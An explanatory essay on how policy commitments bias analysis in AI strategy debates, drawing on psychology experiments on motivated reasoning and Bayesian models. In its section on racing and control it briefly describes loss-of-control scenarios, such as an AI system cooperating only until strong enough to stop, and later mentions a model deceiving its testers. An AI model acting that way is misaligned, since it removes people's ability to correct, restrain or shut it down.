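# Motivated reasoning in AI strategy debates: how policy commitments distort analysis of the US-China race and of AI risk

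## What motivated reasoning is and what the AI strategy dispute is about

Motivated reasoning is gathering or weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants to reach, usually without noticing. People on every side of the AI strategy debate accuse one another of it. They disagree about how fast companies and governments should build advanced AI, whether the United States must stay ahead of China, and what to do about the danger that people lose control of the systems they build. Many of them settled on a policy some time ago and interpret each new event with that policy in mind.

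The arrival of DeepSeek's R1 shows the pattern. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in written steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million. A week later, US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value on the news (Meyer 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*).

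People drew conflicting lessons from R1. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, said it proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Quartz). Dario Amodei, CEO of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded that Washington should tighten its export controls on chips to China (Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). A Brookings commentary from the same week, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), took R1 as a sign that those controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less. In March, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib used R1 to argue that the two countries should stop racing and build AI together (Goldstein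 and Salib (2025), *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*).

At least two of these lessons predate R1. Trump revoked the Biden order the day R1 came out, so R1 cannot have been his reason. Amodei opens his essay by recalling that he had argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. Either lesson could still be right, so the arguments have to be judged separately. Sacks's argument had a weak premise, since China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies, as Meyer pointed out. Amodei's is better supported but seems inconsistent. He estimates that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about fourfold a year, and on that trend a cheap model like DeepSeek's was due. If so, R1 should have changed opinion about the controls very little in either direction, yet he wrote that it made them "even more existentially important than they were a week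 ago". His answer is that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a footrace between two people in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts far ahead may sensibly run, but two runners who start level would do better to call the race off. So the closer China is to the US, the stronger the case for a truce. But they also think the best Chinese model was still a generation behind the best American one, and under their analogy a runner with a comfortable lead should keep going. They can fairly reply that R1 made parity more likely than it had seemed, which is enough to strengthen the case for a truce.

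The Brookings reading may have come too early. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have a significant effect. If he is right, R1 was a poor test of the policy for both supporters and critics.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

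The standard account of what may be happening in such cases comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the correct answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone wants to reach a particular answer.

Both goals influence which beliefs and methods a person uses to reason. Someone who wants to be accurate uses those that seem most appropriate to the problem, while someone who wants a certain conclusion uses those most likely to produce it. In Kunda's example, a student who wants to believe they will succeed academically recalls past successes more readily than failures, and perhaps builds a theory about why people with a certain personality do well. Each memory may be true and the theory may be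 plausible, but the student's search for support is biased. Because the student doesn't notice this, the conclusion feels objective.

People believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", in Kunda's words. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Plentiful evidence limits what they can justify. But much of the argument about AI strategy concerns events that have not happened and intentions that governments do not publish, so a clever person can find a respectable justification for nearly any view.

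Kunda found good evidence that people who want to be accurate think more carefully. She also found that thinking more carefully corrects a bias only when people have a better method available and recognise it as better.

Ideally, a person's beliefs about the facts and their values together determine which policy they support. Decision theorists write the value of a policy *a* as V(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*). For each way the world might be, *s*, one multiplies its probability by how good the outcome would be under that policy, then adds up the results and chooses the policy with the highest total. Liking a policy should not change the probabilities, but in motivated reasoning a person favors a policy first, and their estimates of p(*s*) shift to suit it.

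A small shift in a probability estimate can reverse a policy conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing AI development would forgo 1 unit of benefits, that losing control of AI would do 50 units of harm, and that a pause would remove the danger entirely. Then a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing control is above 2 percent. Someone who dislikes pauses and starts at 4 percent only has to drift to 1 percent to reject the pause, and it is hard to think of an observation available today that would distinguish between the two figures. Someone who wants a pause can drift upward just as easily.

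### Racing, control and chips

Most of the dispute is about AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to build AGI first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. Race dynamics are the pressures such a contest creates. Each side hurries because it expects the other to, and safety testing that takes months starts to seem optional. This can happen even if neither side wants it.

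The usual argument for coming first is that once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could widen with each round of improvement until nobody can catch up. The leader might then use its better AI to build up its weapons and industry, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A different fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down advanced AI systems. This might happen suddenly, if a system cooperates only until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, or gradually, as people hand over one function after another to AI systems.

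*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses these two ideas to sort expert opinion. Andrea Miotti, one of its four authors, heads ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the sorting is useful whatever one thinks of the cause. The paper finds that people who expect one country to dominate and people who expect extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree mainly about whether its operators can control it. A more varied group rejects the shared premise and expects AI to take over much human work without overturning economies or the balance of power.

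The main instrument of American policy here is export controls, US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Biden administration introduced the first sweeping set in October 2022. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and China's own are less capable, which makes chips an appealing choke point. But a Chinese company barred from buying a chip could still rent one in a data centre abroad, a well-known gap in the rules. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap by requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

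### Four positions and what their holders could lose

A policy commitment is a stake in a policy conclusion, through money, career, public record, group membership or moral conviction. Everyone prominent in this dispute has one, so readers can use stakes to decide where to look harder but not to determine who is mistaken.

Some want the United States to build AI as fast as it can. In January 2026 Sacks warned that too much pessimism could cost America the race (Bove 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). In September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, advised, "Run as fast as you can" (*Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, Slashdot 2026, relaying The Guardian). For Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American technology, so he would rather see Chinese AI on American chips than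 push China into making its own.

The financial interests on this side are easy to see. Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical 2026 history of the race narrative. The same article describes a political fund, started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that raised over $100 million to back "pro-AI" candidates. Reputations are also at stake. Trump has called fears of AI catastrophe a "hoax" (Phillips, 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*), and would find that hard to take back. The Transformer article acknowledges that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns. Nvidia defends its position by arguing that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

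Amodei has made the fullest case for keeping a US lead and using it carefully. In his 2025 essay he predicted that AI smarter than almost all people would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, two powers would have such AI, and China might put more of it to military use. Otherwise the democracies would lead, and their lead might last. He wants to deny China only military dominance and to let everyone share the benefits in science and medicine. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar position in November 2026, calling the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models while welcoming an agreement with Beijing on military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

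Chip controls also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has had public shareholders to answer to since it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 (Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*). Its stake is not only financial. Anthropic builds the most capable models because it believes a careful developer should be among the leaders, and if that is wrong, it has spent years speeding up what it warns about. Two of Amodei's statements count against the charge of commercial motive. He wrote in 2025 that people greatly overstated DeepSeek's threat to US AI companies, and in September 2026 he asked the whole industry, including Anthropic, to slow down. A slowdown that bound everybody would cost Anthropic money, though it would also tend to preserve the leader's position.

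A third group wants to slow or stop AI development, by agreement or by law. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a pause until Congress can create an oversight agency. The physicist Max Tegmark promotes a 2025 public statement against building superintelligence under present conditions. His *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides people worried about AI into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race. Campaigners for a pause have staked their reputations, their organisations and often a deep moral conviction on the danger being real and near. If it is not, they will have damaged public trust with a false alarm and delayed useful technology. Employees of AI companies can face the opposite pressure. Tegmark reports that an employee of a leading company wanted to sign the statement but feared the professional consequences.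 One OpenAI employee replied that signing would do no harm there, but others answered that nobody could promise that about the future.

The fourth position treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, whose effects society can pace through adoption, regulation and the courts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have defended a version of it called "normal technology". China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Familiar remedies suit this view. For example, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at New York University, told Phillips that makers of AI should bear some responsibility when criminals use it for fraud, which makes sense with or without superintelligence. People who hold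 this position mainly risk their record as forecasters. If they are wrong, institutions will not have the time to adapt that they counted on.

The people in this dispute don't divide neatly into two camps. Krishnan doubts that AGI is near but serves an administration that wants to move fast. Senator Ted Cruz would rather have "American killer robots" than Chinese ones, but he is also working on a bipartisan bill against catastrophic risks. One person who replied to Tegmark complained that the two camps left out a fairly common view, that people should push hard for global coordination, prepare for a world without it, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. An interested party also funds some of the journalism. Transformer's article discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy,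 the foundation also funded two of the research centres whose people shaped Biden's chip policy.

### The dispute in late 2026

Positions in the dispute became less fixed in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day; Huang had already dissented (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Two weeks later Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their rivalry continued alongside the talks. Huang resigned in November over ties to a Chinese executive whose former firm is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and returned after the market fell and Trump intervened (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). At a summit in Shenzhen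 on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while President Xi Jinping urged China and the US to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had nonetheless agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the second-tier H200, and Bessent told CNBC that Chinese firms were ordering few of them, according to AsiaOne. By early December Amodei had published a second essay, this time with a five-part plan for legislation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

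## How a preferred conclusion bends judgement

Experimenters have observed the process Kunda described in several forms. People examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, and they doubt that a problem is real when they dislike the remedy. They judge a case in favour of the side that pays them, come to believe what they have to argue, and explain away their failed forecasts. The main experiments deal with matters like the death penalty, global warming and a motorcycle accident rather than AI strategy. On these subjects, a researcher can control what each participant reads and see when two people draw different conclusions from the same material.

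### Uneven scrutiny

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies of whether executions deter murder, one finding that they do and the other that they don't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. Students first saw a card with only the result, then a card with the method and some criticisms of it, and rated each study on scales from −8 to 8.

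Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the one that didn't. Opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Guess and Coppock (2020) analysed 118 people who went through the same procedure in 2014 and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points, respectively. This part of the finding is solid. People on the two sides rate the same research differently, and the quality of the methods can't explain it, because the researchers swapped which method went with which result.

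Lord, Ross and Lepper also drew the bolder conclusion that mixed evidence drives people further apart, but that claim has held up badly. After reading both studies, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they favoured it less, by 1.7. However, the 1979 experiment had no control group and relied on the students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found the same polarisation on capital punishment in people's self-reports, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found it. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that genuine polarisation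 happens, but not often.

In the original data, both camps moved the same way when students had seen only the bare results, toward the death penalty after the study that found deterrence and away from it after the other. They diverged once they had read the details and the criticisms. Supporters first reported that the unwelcome result had moved them 0.7 points away from the death penalty. After reading the details, which gave them something to object to, they reported having moved 0.7 points toward it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found the same habit: people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

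People also stop checking evidence sooner when it favours the conclusion they want. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who thought an unchanged strip meant they were ill watched it longer before accepting the result and repeated the test more often, though some of that may be sensible in people with good reason to think they are well.

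According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether they can believe a claim they like, but whether they must believe one they dislike. Someone who wants AI built quickly might read that a model deceived its testers and ask about the prompt and the sample, and whether this would ever happen in ordinary use. Those are good questions, but the reader is biased if they never ask them about a paper reporting that safety training works. A campaigner for a pause can show the same bias by questioning only the reassuring result.

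### Solution aversion

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people doubt a problem because they dislike what they would have to do about it. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated either a carbon tax or another form of regulation, or a free-market policy built on green technology. Among Republicans, 22 percent of those given regulation said they believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55 percent of those given the free-market policy, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). Democrats' answers did not differ between the two policies.

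A further experiment showed the same bias on the other side. People who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the discussion came with a proposal to loosen gun laws. So the Democrats in the climate experiment may have given similar answers under both remedies only because they objected to neither.

Proposing a different remedy, such as a carbon tax, should not change a reader's estimate of warming. Some readers might discount the estimate because they take the mention of a tax as a sign of the writer's agenda, which would be more reasonable than discounting it because they dislike the tax. The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so the 33-point gap probably rests on a few dozen Republicans per group, and the researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. Surveys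 can't settle whether policy preferences shape beliefs about climate change. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicts support for climate policy, most of all among Republicans and independents, but they point out that the influence could run in either direction.

A much larger project gives reason to expect a smaller effect. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, first ran five replication studies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies are persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none raised donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little by party, although theories of targeted messaging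 predict that they should vary. Campbell and Kay are both co-authors. This does not refute the 2014 result, because general attitudes differ from belief in a particular forecast, but an effect of 33 points now looks like an outlier.

People may begin to doubt the danger of losing control of AI when they hear that it calls for a worldwide licensing body, or to doubt Chinese progress when they hear that it calls for an arms race. If either is happening, more people should believe the same warning when it comes with a remedy they can accept.

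### Self-interest

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, tested how people judge the same evidence when they stand to gain from a particular reading of it. Participants played the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and knew that they had. Before bargaining over a settlement, each participant wrote down what a neutral person would think fair and guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. Participants earned a dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the actual award, which was $30,560.

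*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in this series of experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses of what the judge would award averaged almost twice the defendants'. Such mistakes cost money, because each side paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. In the 1997 experiment, the guesses of pairs who settled had differed by about $6,600, compared with about $41,800 for pairs who did not settle.

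The 1995 experiment varied when participants learned which side they were on, as Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some learned their side before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The two sides disagreed less when they had read the file without knowing whom it would help, whereas the order should not have mattered if people were simply bargaining hard. The researchers' explanation was that people find it easier to interpret information in their own favour as they read it than to distort an estimate they have already made.

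Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical tests favored the hypothesis of no effect, so their description of the replication as a success is generous. They also found that people gave more weight to the legal arguments that helped their side, and that this accounted for the entire effect on settlements.

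People's sense of fairness also shifts with their own interests. In a 1979 experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues recount, participants heard that one worker had earned $25 for seven hours and had to say what another should get for ten. They said $35.24 if they were the one who had worked ten hours, and $30.29 if somebody else was. The first answer gives both workers nearly the same hourly wage, a good principle that participants applied less strictly when it benefited someone else.

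A chip exporter and an official who helped write the export controls could read the same report on Chinese chipmaking and reach quite different estimates of how far the controls had set China back. Each would probably suspect the other of bias. Participants whom Babcock and her colleagues warned about this bias expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune.

### Self-persuasion

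A driver in the motorcycle case had at most ten dollars to lose, so money can hardly explain all of the bias. Some of it may come simply from having to argue a side. Competitive debating is a good test of this because the organisers draw lots to decide who argues for and against a motion. Debaters' prior beliefs therefore can't explain any difference between the two sides.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, with 19 motions on subjects such as free movement in the European Union. Debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without research, and filled in a survey just before they spoke. The survey asked how likely certain factual statements were to be true, where the truth would help one side, and how likely their side was to win the same debate in other rooms.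 Good guesses raised the chance of a cash prize. Debaters also divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

After 15 minutes, the two sides' beliefs about the facts differed by 7 percentage points, and their predictions of which side would win elsewhere differed by 6 points. Their choices of charity barely differed. The gap on the facts was larger than the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters, which was under 5 points, although the group was fairly liberal and not strongly divided politically.

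Then they debated for an hour. Debaters heard the other side's best case and could afterwards name more arguments for it than before. The gap on the facts narrowed slightly, to 5 points, and the gap in confidence widened to 8, but neither change was statistically significant. The next day, the gap on the facts was still four-fifths of its size right after the debates. The debates did shrink the differences between left and right, perhaps because many people had argued against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep defending their positions.

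The researchers trace part of the effect to preparation. Debaters think up more arguments for their own side, as they should, but then fail to allow for how one-sided their search was. Tournament judges predicted that the gap between the two sides on the facts would be about 10 points at the two online tournaments, and it was about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros did not clearly reduce the bias.

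Being assigned one side of a legal case can bias people's judgement of it. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to the two sides of a mock Supreme Court argument and asked them who would win. After 40 minutes or less with the case, over half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than a fifth of those on the other side. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2013) reports experiments in which people who had played prosecutor or defence counsel stayed biased after giving up the role, even when they expected substantial payment for an accurate prediction.

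A young analyst whose first task at a think tank is to write the case for tighter chip controls, or for a pause in AI development, may well believe it by the time the paper comes out. The employer has little reason to mind, since believing a case seems to help people argue it. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match the side they were randomly assigned got higher scores.

### Defending a failed forecast

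The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years asking experts to forecast political events, such as the fate of the Soviet Union, and returning to them once the outcome was known. Experts who had said they were 80 percent sure were right only about half the time. Tetlock was as interested in what they said afterwards as in their errors.

In the 1980s, American liberals feared that President Reagan was driving the Soviets back toward Stalinism, while conservatives believed that the Soviet system could not change. Neither camp foresaw how radical Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would be. Tetlock recalls in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that nearly everyone felt vindicated anyway. Conservatives said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to change, and liberals had their own flattering account.

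Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, studied how professional observers of world politics defend their beliefs when judging claims that history very nearly went another way, for example that the hardliners' coup against Gorbachev in 1991 almost succeeded. Experts tended to reject such claims when these threatened their preferred theory of the past, and to accept them when their own forecast had failed and a near miss would rescue it. Both habits were strongest in people who liked simple explanations and settled answers.

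Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) catalogues these defences. A summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists being wrong only about the timing, the predicted outcome almost happening, and bad luck. In the book, forecasters may also say that the forecast's conditions were never met, or that an outside shock upset everything. Some say they made the right mistake, since underrating an enemy would have been worse than overrating one. Others decide after the event that politics is too unpredictable for any forecast to count as a test.

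The explanations people give for a failed forecast can be true. Someone who expected export controls to cripple Chinese AI by now may say the controls need two more years, someone who expected an AI catastrophe may say there nearly was one, and someone who expected progress to stall can always say it is about to. A forecaster with a sound theory would give the same answers as one protecting a bad theory, so it helps to have a written record of what they said beforehand. Tetlock had recorded experts' probabilities in advance, so he could compare how far they changed their minds with how far those probabilities committed them to change. Those who had been wrong generally changed too little.

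### How strong the effect is

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier laboratory experiments on people who had a reason to persuade others. They measured each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. The laboratory effects averaged 0.87 and the debaters' averaged 0.18, about a fifth as much. Journals may prefer large effects, and researchers may pick topics on which people are easily swayed, which could explain some of the gap. The motorcycle case had an effect of about 1 standard deviation in the original study and about half that in the replication.

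Even within the tournaments, the gap on the facts varied greatly by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, it was more than three times the average. We therefore can't use a figure from these studies to adjust someone's opinion about China for bias.

The broadest estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues, *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019). They pooled 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants in total, that compared how people judged the same information when it suited their politics and when it didn't. The correlation between political fit and judgement was about 0.25, so fit accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in judgements. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.24) and conservatives (0.26). *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, another American study, also found liberals and conservatives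 similarly inclined to reject science that conflicted with their attitudes.

In *False Equivalence* (2019), Jonathan Baron and John Jost made two objections to the meta-analysis. The first was that many of the experiments never established how an unbiased person would have answered, so a difference between the two sides does not necessarily show bias in either. The second was that other research does find conservatives more prone to some errors. The first objection matters more here because the AI dispute follows party lines only loosely. It applies less to the motorcycle case and the debates, because chance decided who was on which side.

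*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) suggests that people who are good with numbers can be more prone to motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers to interpret. In one version, the table showed results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, since 75 percent of users improved against 84 percent of the others, but it is easy to look only at the large number 223 and conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Another version presented the same numbers as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. In that version, numerate people did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't,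 and the gap between left and right was widest among them.

The theory of motivated numeracy predicts that people's bias toward answers that fit their ideology increases steadily with their skill with numbers. That would be bad news for a dispute among physicists, economists and computer scientists, but the result has not replicated well. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson and colleagues found the bias but no steady increase with numeracy. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. The claim that skill makes the bias worse is therefore weak, but these studies also give little support to the hope that skill removes it.

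### From students to experts

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public who knew little about the question. Someone who has studied Chinese industrial policy for twenty years knows much more, and fifteen minutes of preparation would presumably not move them by 7 percentage points. Among the debaters, experience helped on matters of fact. Those with more than the median years of debating were about 4 points apart on the facts, compared with about 10 for the rest. Experience made no difference to their predictions of which side would win in the other rooms.

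Professionals also show this bias in the few studies that include them. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on how lawyers decide whether to settle, reports that psychological experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave defendants higher risk scores than experts who believed the defence had, given the same case facts. Babcock and her co-authors cite evidence of self-serving judgements among seasoned negotiators of teachers' contracts and experienced trial lawyers. Tetlock's subjects most resembled the people who argue about AI strategy, because they were experts on world politics with reputations to protect.

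Regular correction might cure an expert of this bias, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that even trial lawyers get enough of it. A lawyer would have to do worse than expected in court many times, and would probably blame the judges for a good while before recognising their own bias. AI strategy offers far less correction. There will be no verdict soon on whether a six-month lead over China is decisive, and no one has a track record of forecasts about losing control of superintelligence. The feedback that does exist comes from narrower questions, such as how good the next Chinese model will be, and a person can do well on those while being quite wrong about the larger ones.

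The bias cost the debaters an average of only 2 euros, with 50 euros at stake. They won the prize for accuracy 65 or 66 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the tournament judges, who had no side to defend. Commentators on AI usually have no money at stake in being accurate, and their salary or audience may depend on the conclusion they reach.

The behaviour of the 1979 students suggests that expert knowledge could make motivated reasoning worse in one respect. The students resisted the unwelcome study only after they had learned enough about it to find fault, and an expert can find fault with almost anything. In the hypothetical example of the pause, a shift of three percentage points was enough to reverse the policy. Debaters shifted by more than that in fifteen minutes, though mostly on questions where their guesses were near 50 percent and had room to move.

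This evidence makes bias among AI experts likely, but it doesn't show that any particular expert is biased. The cleanest experiments worked because they assigned people to sides at random, and nobody randomly assigns AI researchers to support the race or a pause. Lawyers' forecasts raise the same problem. Spamann notes that practising lawyers lean toward their own clients when they predict outcomes, but that they also choose which side to work for, and some may have chosen it because they already thought it would win.

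## Telling motivated reasoning apart from honest disagreement, lobbying and conformity

Suppose an analyst at a Washington think tank wants tighter chip controls and writes that China's government is racing to build AGI. Wanting the controls may have shaped that judgement. But the analyst may always have had a darker view of Beijing than most people, and taken the job because of it. The analyst may also have made the claim because a funder likes it, or because everyone else in the office makes it and the analyst would rather not argue. A reader can't tell from the claim alone whether the analyst's policy preference distorted the reasoning.

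### Different starting beliefs

Two people can weigh the same evidence correctly and still disagree because they began with different estimates of how likely a claim was. In the simplest form of Bayes' rule, a person's odds on the claim after seeing the evidence should equal their odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

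One analyst thinks it 80 percent likely (odds of 4 to 1) that China's government is racing to AGI, and another thinks it 20 percent likely (1 to 4). A newspaper then quotes a Chinese official saying that the race is on, and both analysts consider such a quotation twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first analyst's odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89 percent, and the second's to 1 to 2, or about 33 percent. They are still 56 percentage points apart, though neither has made a mistake. Five independent pieces of evidence of that strength, including the quotation, would bring them to 99 and 89 percent.

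Now suppose that two analysts both start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that China is racing. They see two pieces of evidence, one twice as probable if China is racing and the other twice as probable if it isn't. These cancel out, so both analysts should stay at 50. But one of them wants America to speed up, so he accepts the first piece, explains away the second, and ends at 67 percent. The other wants a truce, does the reverse, and ends at 33. After ten such pairs of evidence, they would be at 99.9 and 0.1 percent. Because their likelihood ratios depend on the policy they want, their estimates move further apart as they see more evidence, whereas those of honest analysts move closer together. Someone who saw only the analysts' final opinions couldn't tell this from an honest disagreement.

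*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) models the difference between motivated and Bayesian reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' rule. The log of a person's final odds equals the log of their starting odds, plus the log of the likelihood ratio, plus φ × *m*. Here *m* is how much more the person would like the claim to be true than false, and φ is how susceptible they are to such wishes. For a perfect Bayesian, φ is zero.

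Even distrust of an unwelcome source can be honest. The official in the newspaper might be well informed and truthful, or might call everything a race. Suppose both analysts initially thought these equally likely, which would give the quotation a likelihood ratio of 2. After reading it, the analyst who started out 80 percent sure of a race should think it 44 percent likely that the official is well informed, and the one who started at 20 percent should think it 17 percent likely. So when supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the same study differently in 1979, that alone did not prove that either side was biased.

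### Experiments that separate wishes from beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, use this point to criticize much of the research. Two designs are common. Experimenters either keep a study's method the same and switch its result, as in the death penalty experiment, or keep the information the same and switch which party endorses it. Either switch changes how welcome the information is to participants, but also how believable it is given their existing views. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar objection in 2019 about climate change. Someone who rejects a climate study may want the right answer as much as anyone but trust different sources.

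Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review this dispute and describe the underlying problem as observational equivalence. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so either the desire or the prior belief could explain the same behaviour. This problem particularly affects claims about clever people. According to *Reasoning about climate change*, recent correlational work found that the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once researchers accounted for prior beliefs.

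Several experimenters have answered the objection with better designs. Thaler asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime and refugees, and had them give answers they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than theirs. The source either always told the truth or always lied, and they didn't know which. Since they thought both directions equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about whether the source was truthful. Yet they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The result held on eight of nine political topics, and again with new participants a year later. People also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true ones that corrected them.

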